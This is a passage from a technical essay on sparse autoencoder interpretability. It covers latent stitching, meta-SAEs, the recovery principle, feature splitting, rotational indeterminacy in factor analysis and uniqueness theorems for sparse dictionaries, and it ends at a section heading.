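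To check, they moved latents between SAEs, a method they call stitching. An SAE's output is a sum with one term per latent, so they could add a latent from a large SAE to a small one without retraining either. If the reconstruction error falls, the small SAE was missing something, and they call the added latent "novel". If the error rises, the small SAE already represented the same information and now counts it twice. In that case, they can replace the small SAE's corresponding latents with the new one.

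There are too many combinations to try them all, so for the GPT-2 SAEs, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* called a latent novel if its cosine similarity with every direction in the small SAE was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were missing from an SAE with 768, and adding them to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One of these novel latents fires on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the small SAE have a cosine similarity with it of only about 0.3. The paper reports that combined dictionaries outperformed ordinary SAEs with the same number of latents, but the combined dictionaries tended to have more latents active at a time, so the comparison wasn't quite fair.

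The small SAEs are clearly incomplete, but the shortcut probably overstates how much is new. Suppose a latent is an equal mixture of three perpendicular directions that the small SAE already has. Its cosine similarity with each is $1/\sqrt3 = 0.58$, so the shortcut would classify it as novel. Adding it would make the reconstruction worse, so stitching would correctly show that it isn't. The best threshold also depends on the model, since 0.4 worked better for Gemma 2 2B.

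Some latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in the smaller one. This looked more like the blue-square case, in which a larger SAE combines features that a smaller one keeps apart, than like splitting. Splitting wouldn't produce this pattern, because it divides one broad latent into several narrower ones.

### An SAE trained on decoder directions

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. They call it a meta-SAE. It approximates each direction $d_i$ as

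$$d_i \approx b + \sum_m a_{im}u_m,$$

where the $u_m$ are the directions of the meta-latents and most of the $a_{im}$ are zero. The first SAE had 49,152 latents, so the meta-SAE had 49,152 training examples and no text at all. It had 2,304 meta-latents, with about 4 active for each latent, and explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions.

The Einstein latent activated meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby activated meta-latents for sports, words starting with R, and references to Ireland, among others. A latent for the Android operating system activated meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities, presumably because Google is based in one.

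The labels came from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It described each latent from texts that activate it, then described each meta-latent from the latents that activate it. To test the descriptions, the researchers showed the model the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, while random guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

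### The comparison with second-order factor analysis

Psychometricians also factor the output of a first analysis. In a second-order model, the starting point for the Schmid–Leiman transformation, the first set of factors explains the items and a smaller set explains the correlations between those factors. The two methods have the same steps but use different material:

| Step | Second-order factor analysis | Meta-SAE |
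|---|---|---|
| First analysis | Finds factors that explain correlations between items | Finds latents that reconstruct activations |
| Input to the second analysis | Correlations between the factors | Decoder directions of the latents |
| Second analysis | Finds fewer factors that explain those correlations | Finds fewer directions that reconstruct those directions |
| Information left out | How similar the factors' loadings are | When and how strongly each latent fires |

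If $D$ holds the decoder directions as columns and $C$ is the covariance matrix of the latents' activations, the covariance matrix of the reconstructed activations is $DCD'$. A second-order analysis would use $C$, while a meta-SAE uses $D$. Neither matrix determines the other, so the two methods can give different results.

Two latents can have similar directions even when their activations are almost uncorrelated. For example, an SAE might have latents for Einstein, Max Planck and Werner Heisenberg, where each direction is an equal mixture of three orthogonal directions, one for scientists, one for Germans and one for the individual. Any two of these latents then have a cosine similarity of 2/3. But a token hardly ever names two physicists. If each latent fires on 0.1% of tokens and no two fire on the same token, their activations correlate at −0.001.

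Suppose three other latents have directions at right angles to each other. One fires on digits, one on sums of money and one on company accounts. Each fires on 1% of tokens, and any two fire together on 0.8%.

| | Three physicists | Three financial latents |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of directions | 0.67 | 0 |
| Squared length one meta-latent can explain | 78% | 33% |
| Correlation of activations | −0.001 | 0.80 |
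| Loadings on a second-order factor | None to find | 0.89 |

The 33% is the lowest possible value for three directions, so the financial latents have nothing in common in the meta-SAE, although they have a strong common factor in the second-order analysis. The physicist latents show the opposite pattern. The meta-SAE is the better guide to atomicity here, because the physicist latents do share parts, while the financial latents only fire on the same tokens.

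The meta-SAE can split the Einstein latent because its respondents are latents instead of texts. Every text about Einstein is about a German scientist, so "German" and "scientist" never vary separately among those texts. They do among latents, since a latent for Beethoven should contain "German" and a latent for Newton should contain "scientist". If the meta-SAE had only the three physicists to learn from, it would find a single "German scientist" direction.

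Levinson's experiment penalized decoder directions that a meta-SAE could easily reconstruct. With the best settings, the average absolute correlation between the firing of two latents fell by 7.5%. With the strongest penalty, it rose by 2.6–3.8%, apparently because the penalty forced directions apart even when there was good reason for them to be similar. So in a real SAE, directions and correlations are related, but not closely enough for one kind of evidence to replace the other.

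### Whether the Einstein latent has parts

If the decoder directions have length 1 and roughly cancel out on average, the explained part of a typical direction has length $\sqrt{0.555} = 0.74$ and the unexplained part has length 0.67. The four active meta-latents each account for about 14% of the squared length, so the unexplained 45% is about three times as large as the share of any one of them.

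The meta-SAE also couldn't have represented what is specific to Einstein. Each meta-latent is active for about 85 latents on average ($4\times49{,}152/2{,}304$), so none can be reserved for a single person. Apart from the capital E, the description of Einstein would fit Planck equally well. The model may have a separate Einstein feature in the remainder. The latent would then still be non-atomic, but the published list would omit what is probably the latent's main component.

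However, 55% is far more than chance would give, so the decoder directions do have a lot in common. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 entries, and the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of another random direction. A trained dictionary would explain more than a random one, even on random data, but it would be unlikely to get close to 55%.

The 73% accuracy is weaker evidence. If GPT-4o-mini recognised some latents and guessed the rest, it recognised about 66%. The four wrong options were random latents, so "science" alone would often be enough to pick out Einstein. Planck and Newton would have been harder alternatives. The meta-latent descriptions were also based on descriptions of latents that may have included the right answer, though only as one among dozens. The test shows that the labels fit a latent's general topic, which would be true whether meta-latents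 were parts of latents or just groups of similar ones.

This last distinction is the main difficulty. Suppose the model has one indivisible feature for each physicist and has learned similar directions for them because their names lead to similar continuations. The three directions could then have exactly the same cosine similarities as in the constructed example, and any method that uses only those directions would return the same decomposition.

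Leask and colleagues also found that the meta-latents closely resemble latents in an SAE of similar size trained directly on the model's activations. Replacing the meta-latents' directions with those of ordinary latents made the reconstruction only slightly worse. This suggests that the model uses a "scientist" direction, but the two SAEs would agree even if there were no separate scientist feature. A small SAE with too few latents to have one for each physicist would cover them all with something like their average, as the meta-SAE does.

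Testing the latent on different inputs and intervening on the model's activations would give better evidence. If "scientist" is a part of the Einstein latent, the phrase "a scientist" should activate the scientist direction without the additional directions specific to particular people. Removing the German direction from the activation at "Einstein" should make the model worse at predicting his nationality without affecting its predictions of his profession. Even if both tests succeed, splitting the latent might not be worthwhile. Levinson, who wants latents to be more atomic, concedes that Einstein may be a good use of a dictionary element.

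### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues start from the opposite assumption. They suppose that atomic features exist, so that each activation is a sum of at most $K$ of them, and work out what SAEs of different sizes should then learn. (They also prove that this set of features is unique under certain conditions.)

Their main result is the recovery principle, which says that as a dictionary grows, it recovers more and more of the atomic features, starting with the most common. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active. Rank the features from most to least common, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of the frequencies of all features after the first $m$. A dictionary of size $m$ recovers every feature with

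$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or on the total number of features.

The reasoning is similar to choosing words for a small vocabulary. If a tree often appears beside a pavement, a single word for the pair saves space. But describing a tree on its own then takes two words, one for the pair and another that cancels the pavement. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are no less efficient in that case, and they work in more situations.

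The guarantee is fairly weak. If the frequencies fall as $1/i^2$, then $T(m)$ is about $1/m$, and the condition becomes $i \le \sqrt{m/C}$. Even with $C=1$, the guarantee covers only 64 features for a dictionary of 4,096 latents and 362 for one of 131,072. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share.

The principle leads to three predictions:

1. Many latents in a small SAE should have a match in every larger SAE trained on the same data.
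2. SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both.
3. A large enough SAE should recover both parent features and their children.

The third prediction implies that a parent lost through feature splitting should come back once the dictionary is large enough. Peng and colleagues explain this using "molecules", their term for latents that combine several atomic features. Suppose the atomic features are pet, cat and dog. With one latent for these features, an SAE would learn mostly pet with a little cat and dog. With two, it would learn pet-and-cat and pet-and-dog, and neither latent would fire on all pets. With three, it could learn pet, cat and dog separately.

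They suggest that molecules also explain why the latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio lie close to the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. On this view, each of these latents contains part of a common feature for the area.

### Dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that a computer can compare texts. They trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes on about 90 million vectors from each model. They let 32 latents fire per vector in SAEs up to size 4,096, 64 in larger ones, and 128 in the two largest.

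The earlier figure of about 70% for SAEs with 4,096 latents comes from testing the first prediction. The exact shares were 73% for one model and 69% for the other when the researchers compared directions, and 60% and 66% when they compared activations.

The share was lower for SAEs with 32,768 latents, at 49% and 39%, but a control with different random seeds shows that size isn't the main reason. For the first model, only 54% of the 32,768 latents had a match in another SAE of the same size, so moving to larger sizes lost slightly more latents than retraining did. The unmatched latents were mostly rare, as the principle predicts. In SAEs with 16,384 or more latents, a persistent latent was more common than a non-persistent one in 80–92% of random pairs.

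To test the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five data sets, including one built from Wikipedia-based sources and one without them. Between 26% and 59% of the SAE directions matched across data sets, compared with at most 15% of principal components (median 1%). Principal components are a rather easy baseline to beat, because they must be at right angles to each other and depend on the overall spread of the data. The centres of ordinary clusters would be a harder baseline, since common topics could produce similar clusters in different data sets even without atomic features.

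To test the third prediction, they used labelled categories with a known hierarchy: first letters and two-letter prefixes of words, continents and countries of cities, and the taxonomy of living things. For each category, they found the single latent that best detected it. Average accuracy at every level was highest in dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

They also found parents that vanish and return. The table shows the share of words that the best latent for "starts with A" detects, by the word's first two letters:

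| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle-sized dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" activated on most of these words instead, and each of their directions contained some of the direction for A.

The parent's return in the largest SAE isn't clear evidence for an effect of size, because that SAE also had four times as many active latents as the other two. When the researchers allowed 128 active latents at smaller sizes as well, the dip disappeared. They conclude that feature splitting may mainly come from allowing too few active latents, which seems right.

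Matches between dictionaries aren't direct evidence of atomic features either. Two learned directions can have a cosine similarity of 0.7, the threshold for a match, even if each is 33 degrees away from the true direction, and they can be further away if both are off in the same way. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) found such errors in 200 training runs on artificial data with 256 known features. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but only 0.42% of the features had a latent with a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more. The recovery principle applies only if the SAE uses no more active latents than the data need, so an SAE that spreads each input over many latents could reconstruct it well without contradicting the theorem. Still, the result is a reason not to treat good reconstruction as a sign of recovery.

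### Where the two accounts conflict

They both imply that small dictionaries are incomplete. The recovery principle predicts that a larger SAE will contain latents that a smaller one lacks, and stitching found such latents. The figures also measure different things. Most of a small dictionary can persist in a large one even when nearly all of the large one's latents are new. The 73% of 4,096 latents that persist are only about 3,000 latents, or 2% of the largest dictionary.

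The two accounts conflict over which latents are made of which. Leask and colleagues describe latents of a large SAE as sums of latents from a small one, and Peng and colleagues do the reverse. They wrote a "transform" latent from an SAE with 4,096 latents as a sum of 17 latents from the one with 131,072, including ones for the general idea of transforming, the *Transformers* films and electrical transformers. The squared error was only 5%, but this is one hand-picked example. The meta-SAE covers a whole dictionary but leaves 45% unexplained.

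Writing one set of directions as combinations of another doesn't show which set is more basic. If $u = (a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $v = (a-b)/\sqrt2$, then $a = (u+v)/\sqrt2$ and $b = (u-v)/\sqrt2$, so each pair can be written in terms of the other. Preferring one set requires a further reason, such as its activations being sparser or the model using its directions separately.

The experiments also differ in ways that could explain much of the disagreement:

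| | Leask and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of activations | Layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, one vector per token | Two embedding models, one vector per text |
| Entries per vector | 768 | 3,072 and 4,096 |
| Dictionary sizes | 768 to 98,304 | 512 to 131,072 |
| Active latents | 35 to 44 on average | 32, rising to 128 |
| Source of sparsity | Penalty on activations | Fixed limit on active latents |

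The number of active latents is probably the most important difference. In the SAE with 49,152 latents, about 42 were active at a time. If Einstein and the six things in the published list each had a latent, a single mention of him would use a sixth of the active latents, leaving the rest to represent grammar, position and everything else about the context. One latent for the whole bundle would use only one of the 42. By Peng and colleagues' account, we should expect to find molecules in these SAEs.

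Dorrell's result rules out separate parent and child latents that both fire whenever the child does, but it concerns the standard loss, which penalizes every unit of activation. A TopK SAE adds no penalty for keeping the parent active as long as the number of active latents stays within the limit, so the two theories are compatible.

The recovery principle also assumes that feature strengths vary freely. In the earlier example of "short", the "starts with S" latent could stay at zero because the two features always had the same strength. Suppose instead that "starts with S" has strength 0.2 and "short" has strength 0.9. The latent that absorbed both would add 0.9 of the S direction, and the "starts with S" latent would need an activation of −0.7 to correct it. Activations can't be negative, so absorption now causes an error. Whether this helps with Einstein depends on whether his Germanness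 varies in strength from one mention to another, which neither group measured. Einstein also has several parents, but the theorem for hierarchies covers only families with a single parent.

The models may differ as well. An embedding model has to summarise the content of a text, whereas a middle layer of GPT-2 also carries whatever later layers need to predict the next token. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the internal activations of language models next. There is a hint that the results may not carry over. When Leask and colleagues looked for the single best latent for categories in eight labelled data sets, larger dictionaries weren't consistently better. But the number of active latents in these dictionaries hardly grew with size, so this result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

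### A test on the same dictionaries

The obvious experiment is to vary dictionary size and sparsity separately on the same activations. One could train TopK SAEs with 3,072 and 49,152 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, using 40, 80 and 160 active latents at each size, and do the same for an embedding model. A meta-SAE trained on each large dictionary would show how much its directions have in common, and one trained on random directions would show how much overlap to expect by chance.

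If composition comes mainly from dictionary size, the meta-SAE should explain about as much with 160 active latents as with 40. If it comes from having too few active latents, the share explained should fall towards the level for random directions. A small result from Peng and colleagues points to the second outcome. Among their latents for words starting with A, the median cosine similarity fell from 0.14 in an SAE with 32,768 latents to 0.01 in one with 131,072. But the larger SAE also had twice as many active latents, so this result doesn't separate size from sparsity either.

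As a second check, if the large SAE has latents for German things and for scientists, an auditor can see whether they fire on "Einstein". They should not fire if the dictionary contains molecules, because the Einstein latent already supplies their directions, but they should fire alongside it if the dictionary contains atoms. Allowing more and more active latents wouldn't be a safe way to get a dictionary of atoms, though. In the absorption experiments on Gemma-2-2B, a TopK SAE with 640 active latents had latents that responded to many different letters.

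A factor analysis could then use the directions that the meta-SAE finds. The auditor would take several hundred texts that mention Einstein, subtract the Einstein latent's contribution from each activation, and measure what is left along the directions for German things, scientists and fame. If texts about his emigration have more left along the German direction than texts about relativity, and the other directions don't follow the same pattern, the model varies these properties separately and the latent isn't atomic. If nothing varies beyond noise, the directions themselves are the only evidence for dividing the latent.

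## Rotational indeterminacy and the conditions under which sparse features are unique

Two sets of directions can fit the same data equally well and still suggest different underlying parts. Factor analysts have argued about this since the 1930s, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone began to use models with several factors. In ordinary factor analysis, the correlations cannot determine which set is right. If the features are sparse, an analyst has more information for choosing between sets, and several theorems give conditions under which only one set is possible.

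### Four detectors and a 45-degree turn

If the factors are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the common factor model gives the items the covariance matrix $\Lambda\Lambda'+\Psi$. Let $Q$ be any orthogonal matrix. Such a matrix turns or reflects the factor axes without stretching them, so $QQ'=I$. Then

$$(\Lambda Q)(\Lambda Q)' = \Lambda QQ'\Lambda' = \Lambda\Lambda'.$$

The turned loadings $\Lambda Q$ imply the same correlations as $\Lambda$, so no fit index can choose between them. This is rotational indeterminacy.

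Suppose an auditor has four detectors for Levinson's "too" latent, two for the sense in "too hot" and two for the sense in "me too". Each loads 0.8 on the factor for its own sense and 0 on the other. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives these loadings:

| Detectors | Original factor 1 | Original factor 2 | Turned factor 1 | Turned factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two for "too hot" | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
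| Two for "me too" | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Rotation leaves the correlations between detectors unchanged. Detectors for the same sense correlate at $0.8^2=0.64$ before rotation and $0.32+0.32=0.64$ after it, and detectors for different senses correlate at 0 before and $0.32-0.32=0$ after. But the original loadings describe two unrelated senses, while the rotated ones describe a general "too" factor and a contrast between its uses. An auditor who saw only the rotated version might take the latent for a parent feature.

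The model fits equally well at every other rotation angle. With $k$ factors there are $k(k-1)/2$ free angles, so ten factors have 45. If the factors may correlate, any invertible matrix can replace the orthogonal matrix $Q$, which allows even more solutions.

When there is only one factor, its loadings are fixed except for their sign, because the only 1×1 orthogonal matrices are 1 and −1. Rotation also never changes the number of factors, so it can't make a latent wrongly pass or fail a one-factor test. It does matter once a latent has failed and the auditor wants to know what its parts are.

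### Simple structure and varimax

Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation with the most zero loadings, so that each item depends on as few factors as possible, and called this simple structure. To check for it in a data set, he plotted pairs of factors and looked for what he called radial streaks, in which most points lie near the origin or along two lines through it. He then turned the axes by hand until they followed the streaks. In *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, Rohe and Zeng (2020) quote his surprise that such a plausible idea met "a storm of protest from the statisticians".

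Henry Kaiser automated the search in 1958 with varimax, which is still the most popular method. It looks for the rotation that maximises

$$V=\sum_{\ell}\left[\frac1n\sum_i\lambda_{i\ell}^4-\left(\frac1n\sum_i\lambda_{i\ell}^2\right)^2\right],$$

where $\lambda_{i\ell}$ is the loading of item $i$ on factor $\ell$. The expression in brackets is the variance of the squared loadings on one factor, which is high when some loadings are large and the others are near zero. For the "too" detectors, the squared loadings on each original factor are 0.64, 0.64, 0 and 0, with a variance of 0.10. After the turn they are all 0.32 and the variance is 0, so varimax picks the original version.

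That happens to be the right answer here, but varimax would give it even if the language model really had a general "too" feature and a contrast. For the San Francisco probes, with their round loadings, three uncorrelated factors reproduce all the correlations. One rotation has a general factor on which all nine probes load 0.67, plus two contrasts between contexts. Varimax instead gives one factor per context, with loadings of 0.72 for the context's own probes and 0.22 for the rest. The only sign of the city is then the small loadings, which an analyst would probably ignore. Whether an exploratory analysis finds a general factor therefore depends partly on which rotation the analyst chooses.

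### When the choice becomes a discovery

Correlations describe only how pairs of items vary together. When the factors are normally distributed, the data have no other structure. Independent normal variables with equal variance form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. A theorem James Clerk Maxwell published in 1860 shows that no other independent variables have this property. Rohe and Zeng argue that statisticians mistakenly extended rotational indeterminacy from normal factors to factors in general.

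The two rare triggers from the earlier example are far from normal. A and B each occur in 1% of texts, independently of each other. Score each as 1 or 0 and turn the axes by 45 degrees, which gives

$$u=\frac{A+B}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{A-B}{\sqrt2}.$$

The variables $u$ and $v$ are uncorrelated, so factor analysis permits them, but they are not independent. Among 10,000 texts, $u$ is nonzero on 199 and $v$ on 198. If they were independent, both would be nonzero on about 4 texts, but both are nonzero on 198. Only the original axes give independent variables.

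Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for axes along which the components of the data are statistically independent. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) contrasts it with principal component analysis, which imposes independence only "up to the second order", meaning that the components are uncorrelated. Wang and Seigal restate Comon's main theorem in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024). Suppose an invertible matrix mixes independent sources into an equal number of observed variables. Then the data determine the matrix, apart from the order and scale of its columns, if and only if at most one source is normally distributed.

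Rohe and Zeng prove that varimax can do the same job. Their condition concerns kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable's deviation from its mean, divided by its squared variance. A normal variable has a kurtosis of 3, and variables with heavier tails have more. Take independent factors $s_j$ with mean 0, variance 1 and kurtosis $\kappa_j$, and mix them with weights $r_j$ whose squares add up to 1. A short calculation gives

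$$E\Bigl[\bigl(\textstyle\sum_j r_js_j\bigr)^4\Bigr]=3+\sum_j r_j^4(\kappa_j-3).$$

If every factor's kurtosis $\kappa_j$ is above 3, the kurtosis of a rotated axis is largest when a single factor gets all the weight. Varimax on the factor scores maximises a sum of their fourth powers, so with enough data it recovers the original factors, up to order and sign. For the rare triggers, each original axis has a kurtosis of 98, compared with 50.5 for each rotated axis.

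They also prove that any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, has a kurtosis above 3. Thurstone's search for zeros was thus an indirect check that the rotation could be found. SAE latents easily meet the five-sixths condition, since even in the smallest dictionary that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small, an average latent fires on only about 5% of tokens.

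In Rohe and Zeng's main example, a table of the words in 300,000 New York Times articles, the principal components show clear radial streaks, and varimax lines them up with the axes. The streaks are good evidence that the factors aren't normally distributed, but they don't establish that the factors are independent, which the theorem also requires. The theory is still developing. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) examines when varimax breaks down as the number of factors grows or the tails get lighter, and *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) proposes finding the factors one at a time.

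Varimax fails to separate properties that are common. A yes-or-no property that holds for half of all texts has a kurtosis of 1, so the sum in the formula is negative and mixing the factors raises it. If the two properties were whether a text is formal and whether it is in the past tense, varimax would return two mixtures of them. ICA methods that use any departure from normality avoid this problem.

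ICA could in principle recover even the city factor. The San Francisco model has a general factor, the city, and three group factors, but their loadings span only three dimensions, so correlations can't determine the fourth factor. By an older result that Wang and Seigal cite, if the sources are independent and none is normal, the data determine every column of loadings as long as no two columns are parallel, however many columns there are. The city's column, with 0.6 for all nine probes, isn't parallel to any group's column. The result would still hold if the probes had normally distributed errors. However, the auditor would need a lot of data, and the topics of a text are rarely independent.

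### More directions than dimensions

An SAE's dictionary similarly has many more directions than the activation vector has entries. Wang and Seigal point out that in this case one may still be able to recover the directions but not the sources. Even if we knew the true dictionary, we couldn't work out which features were active by ordinary algebra. With 49,152 latents and 768 entries, the codes that reconstruct a given activation have at least 48,384 free dimensions.

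The smallest example is a plane with directions for blue, square and blue-square. The activation for a blue square can be written as the sum of the blue and square directions, as $\sqrt2$ times the blue-square direction, or as any weighted average of these two codes. The averages use all three latents, so allowing at most two active latents leaves only the first two codes, and allowing at most one leaves only the blue-square code.

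Let $D$ be a dictionary and let $z$ and $z'$ be two codes for the same activation, each with at most $K$ active latents. Then $D(z-z')=0$, and $z-z'$ has at most $2K$ nonzero entries. If no $2K$ columns of $D$ are linearly dependent, $z-z'$ must be zero and the code is unique. The smallest number of linearly dependent columns is called the spark of the dictionary, so the condition is that the spark exceeds $2K$. In the plane the spark is 3, which is enough for $K=1$ but not $K=2$. In 768 dimensions the spark is at most 769, so the guarantee covers at most 384 active latents. The condition is hard to check because computing the spark is NP-hard, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes.

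The spark also ignores near misses. Three directions that almost lie in a plane would pass, though a tiny error in the activation could change the code completely. The restricted isometry condition is stricter. Its lower half, which is the part that matters for uniqueness, requires

$$\|Dv\|\ge\gamma\|v\|$$

for every $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries and some fixed $\gamma>0$. If two codes both rebuild an activation to within an error of $\varepsilon$, they then differ by at most $2\varepsilon/\gamma$. For two directions with a cosine similarity of $\rho$, the smallest value of $\|Dv\|^2/\|v\|^2$ is $1-\rho$. A pair at 0.7, the threshold that researchers use for a match, therefore limits $\gamma$ to 0.55. A dictionary that contains blue, square and blue-square has $\gamma=0$ for any $K$ above 1, so the condition excludes it from the start.

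Whether the condition is realistic depends on the number of dimensions, the number of directions $m$, and the number of directions active at a time, $K$. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives the usual requirement from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, as at least $CK\ln(m/K)$ dimensions, where $C$ is a constant. With 49,152 directions and 42 active at a time, this is about $297C$. GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions would suffice if $C$ were below 2.6 and the directions were as well spread as random ones. Learned directions probably aren't, since related features tend to have similar directions.

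### When the dictionary is unknown as well

An SAE has to find the directions and the codes together. A three-feature example shows the idea behind the uniqueness theorems. Suppose a model represents blue, square and large with linearly independent directions, and every input has exactly two of these properties, in varying strengths. The representations of blue squares then spread out over the plane containing the blue and square directions, and those of large blue things spread out over the plane containing the blue and large directions. The two planes meet only along the blue direction, so the data determine that direction. The square and large directions are determined in the same way.

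No other three latents can describe these inputs with two active at a time. Each plane needs two directions to span it, and any direction other than the original three lies in at most one of the planes, so a dictionary with none of the originals would need six latents.

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved a general version. According to Hillar and Sommer, their result requires that both dictionaries satisfy the spark condition, that each possible set of $K$ features occur in at least $K+1$ examples, and that the examples have no coincidental linear dependences. This takes $(K+1)\binom mK$ activations, or nine in the example. Hillar and Sommer dropped the requirements on the rival dictionary and its codes, except for the limit of $K$ latents per activation. Their theorem uses $K\binom mK^2$ suitably chosen activations, or 18 in the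 example. Any method that reconstructs them all this sparsely must have found the original dictionary, up to the order and scale of its directions.

Both theorems require every combination to occur, which is unrealistic, because an object of one colour can't be both red and blue. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) requires only enough combinations to single out each feature, meaning that the combinations containing it have no other feature in common. Three colours and three shapes meet this condition. Blue, for example, occurs with squares, circles and triangles, and is the only feature in all three combinations. The result also allows for noise, with an error in the directions that grows in proportion to it, and for a dictionary that is somewhat too large. However, the guarantee weakens quickly as latents are added. For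 the colours and shapes, it covers all six features with six latents, four with seven, two with eight and none with nine.

The sample sizes in all three theorems are impractically large for a language model. They grow with the number of ways to choose the active latents, which is about $10^{146}$ for 42 active latents out of 49,152. These sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary, so the theorems don't rule out that an SAE will succeed with less data, though they don't guarantee it.

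### The factor of two

The classical theorems compare dictionaries that have the same number of active latents and, mostly, the same size. Peng and colleagues widen the comparison in the uniqueness theorem that precedes their recovery principle. They assume that there is an atomic dictionary with $M$ features, at most $K$ of them active at once, and that it satisfies the lower half of the restricted isometry condition. They also assume that the features are rich, meaning that for every set of $K$ features, the strengths that occur don't all fit into a finite number of smaller subspaces. In the three-feature example, this means that the blue squares can't all lie on a few lines in their plane.

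Now take any other dictionary that satisfies the same isometry condition and rebuilds every activation exactly. It must be identical to the atomic one, apart from the order of the latents, if any of the following holds:

- it has the same size and the same maximum number of active latents;
- it has a lower maximum number of active latents;
- it is smaller and its maximum is less than $2K$.

So no exact dictionary describes the inputs with fewer active latents, and any smaller exact dictionary must use at least twice as many on some inputs. For instance, if each token has at most 40 atomic features, a smaller exact dictionary would need at least 80 active latents for some tokens.

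Uniqueness depends mainly on the richness condition, as a change to the three-feature example shows. Suppose blue and square always have equal strength when they occur together, and the same holds for the other two pairs. The activations then lie on three lines instead of three planes. A dictionary with latents for blue-square, large-blue and large-square reconstructs every activation exactly with one active latent. It meets the theorem's conditions with $K=1$, so these three compositions are the atoms in the theorem's sense. A dictionary with latents for blue, square and large is equally exact, but the theorem does not exclude it because it needs two active latents per input.

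This needn't be a mistake. If a model never uses blue and square in different proportions, its activations give little reason to think they are separate. But "atomic" in the theorem means part of the most economical description, which is not quite the same as indivisible in the model, and later layers might still read the two directions separately. The theorem also assumes that atomic features exist rather than showing it, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, and its conclusion is strong enough that one might doubt the assumption.

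### Theorems about SAEs

These results concern the dictionary that fits best, regardless of the method used to find it. Since 2025, several groups have proved results specifically about SAEs.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond*, study an SAE whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder. They prove that it recovers the true features if it has enough latents, a sparse activation function such as ReLU or TopK, and features so sparse that an activation almost never contains two of them. For 99% of nonzero activations to contain only one feature, the average number of active features per token would have to be about 0.02, while the SAEs for GPT-2 Small use around 40. Cui and colleagues also call their conditions necessary, but they support this with small counterexamples, which show that recovery can fail when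 a condition is not met, not that it always does. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) has a theorem for the more realistic case where the number of features is unknown. The theorem identifies the smallest set of features that meets its conditions.

Most stability tests compare directions, but an auditor mainly uses activations. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that agreement on directions doesn't guarantee agreement on activations. They construct a dictionary for which, given any encoder, another encoder reconstructs the data equally accurately but activates different latents on some inputs. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* similarly concludes that even exact reconstruction with the correct dictionary doesn't ensure the right activations.

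To fix this, they require restricted isometry only for combinations of latents that occur in the data. Unlike the full condition, this is easy to measure in a trained SAE. If reconstruction is also fairly accurate and the combinations are varied enough, the directions and activations are nearly unique. They also allow negative activations, because ordinary SAEs often contain pairs of latents with opposite directions. Such a pair badly violates the isometry condition, since adding the same amount to both activations leaves the reconstruction unchanged. With these and other changes, their SAEs were more stable and had lower reconstruction error than standard TopK SAEs.

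Uniqueness in this sense means that separate training runs agree. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) calls this statistical identifiability and distinguishes it from structural identifiability, which means that the result matches the true sources. Agreement is necessary for such a match but doesn't guarantee it, since every run might find the same blue-square latent.

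A match with the truth also requires the model's activations to be sums of feature directions. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) derives conditions for this in networks trained to classify, a description that also fits a language model choosing the next token. If the network has at least as many dimensions as the labels depend on, its best possible activations are a linear function of the underlying variables, apart from a part that doesn't affect the output. If those variables are also sparse and a spark condition holds, they can be recovered individually. With too few dimensions, the best network generally distorts the variables nonlinearly, so no list of directions would be exactly right.

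With $N$ data points and at least $N(N+1)/2$ latents, one can rewrite the standard training problem so that every local optimum is also global, and training can no longer get stuck in a bad solution. Dorrell warns, however, that an SAE this wide gives each direction in the data its own latent, because a latent for an exact mixture of blue and square incurs a smaller penalty than separate latents for the two. A limit on the number of active latents, which Peng and colleagues assume, removes this incentive when it allows both separate latents to be active. The loss function therefore helps determine which dictionary is uniquely optimal.

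### How the conditions fail in a language model

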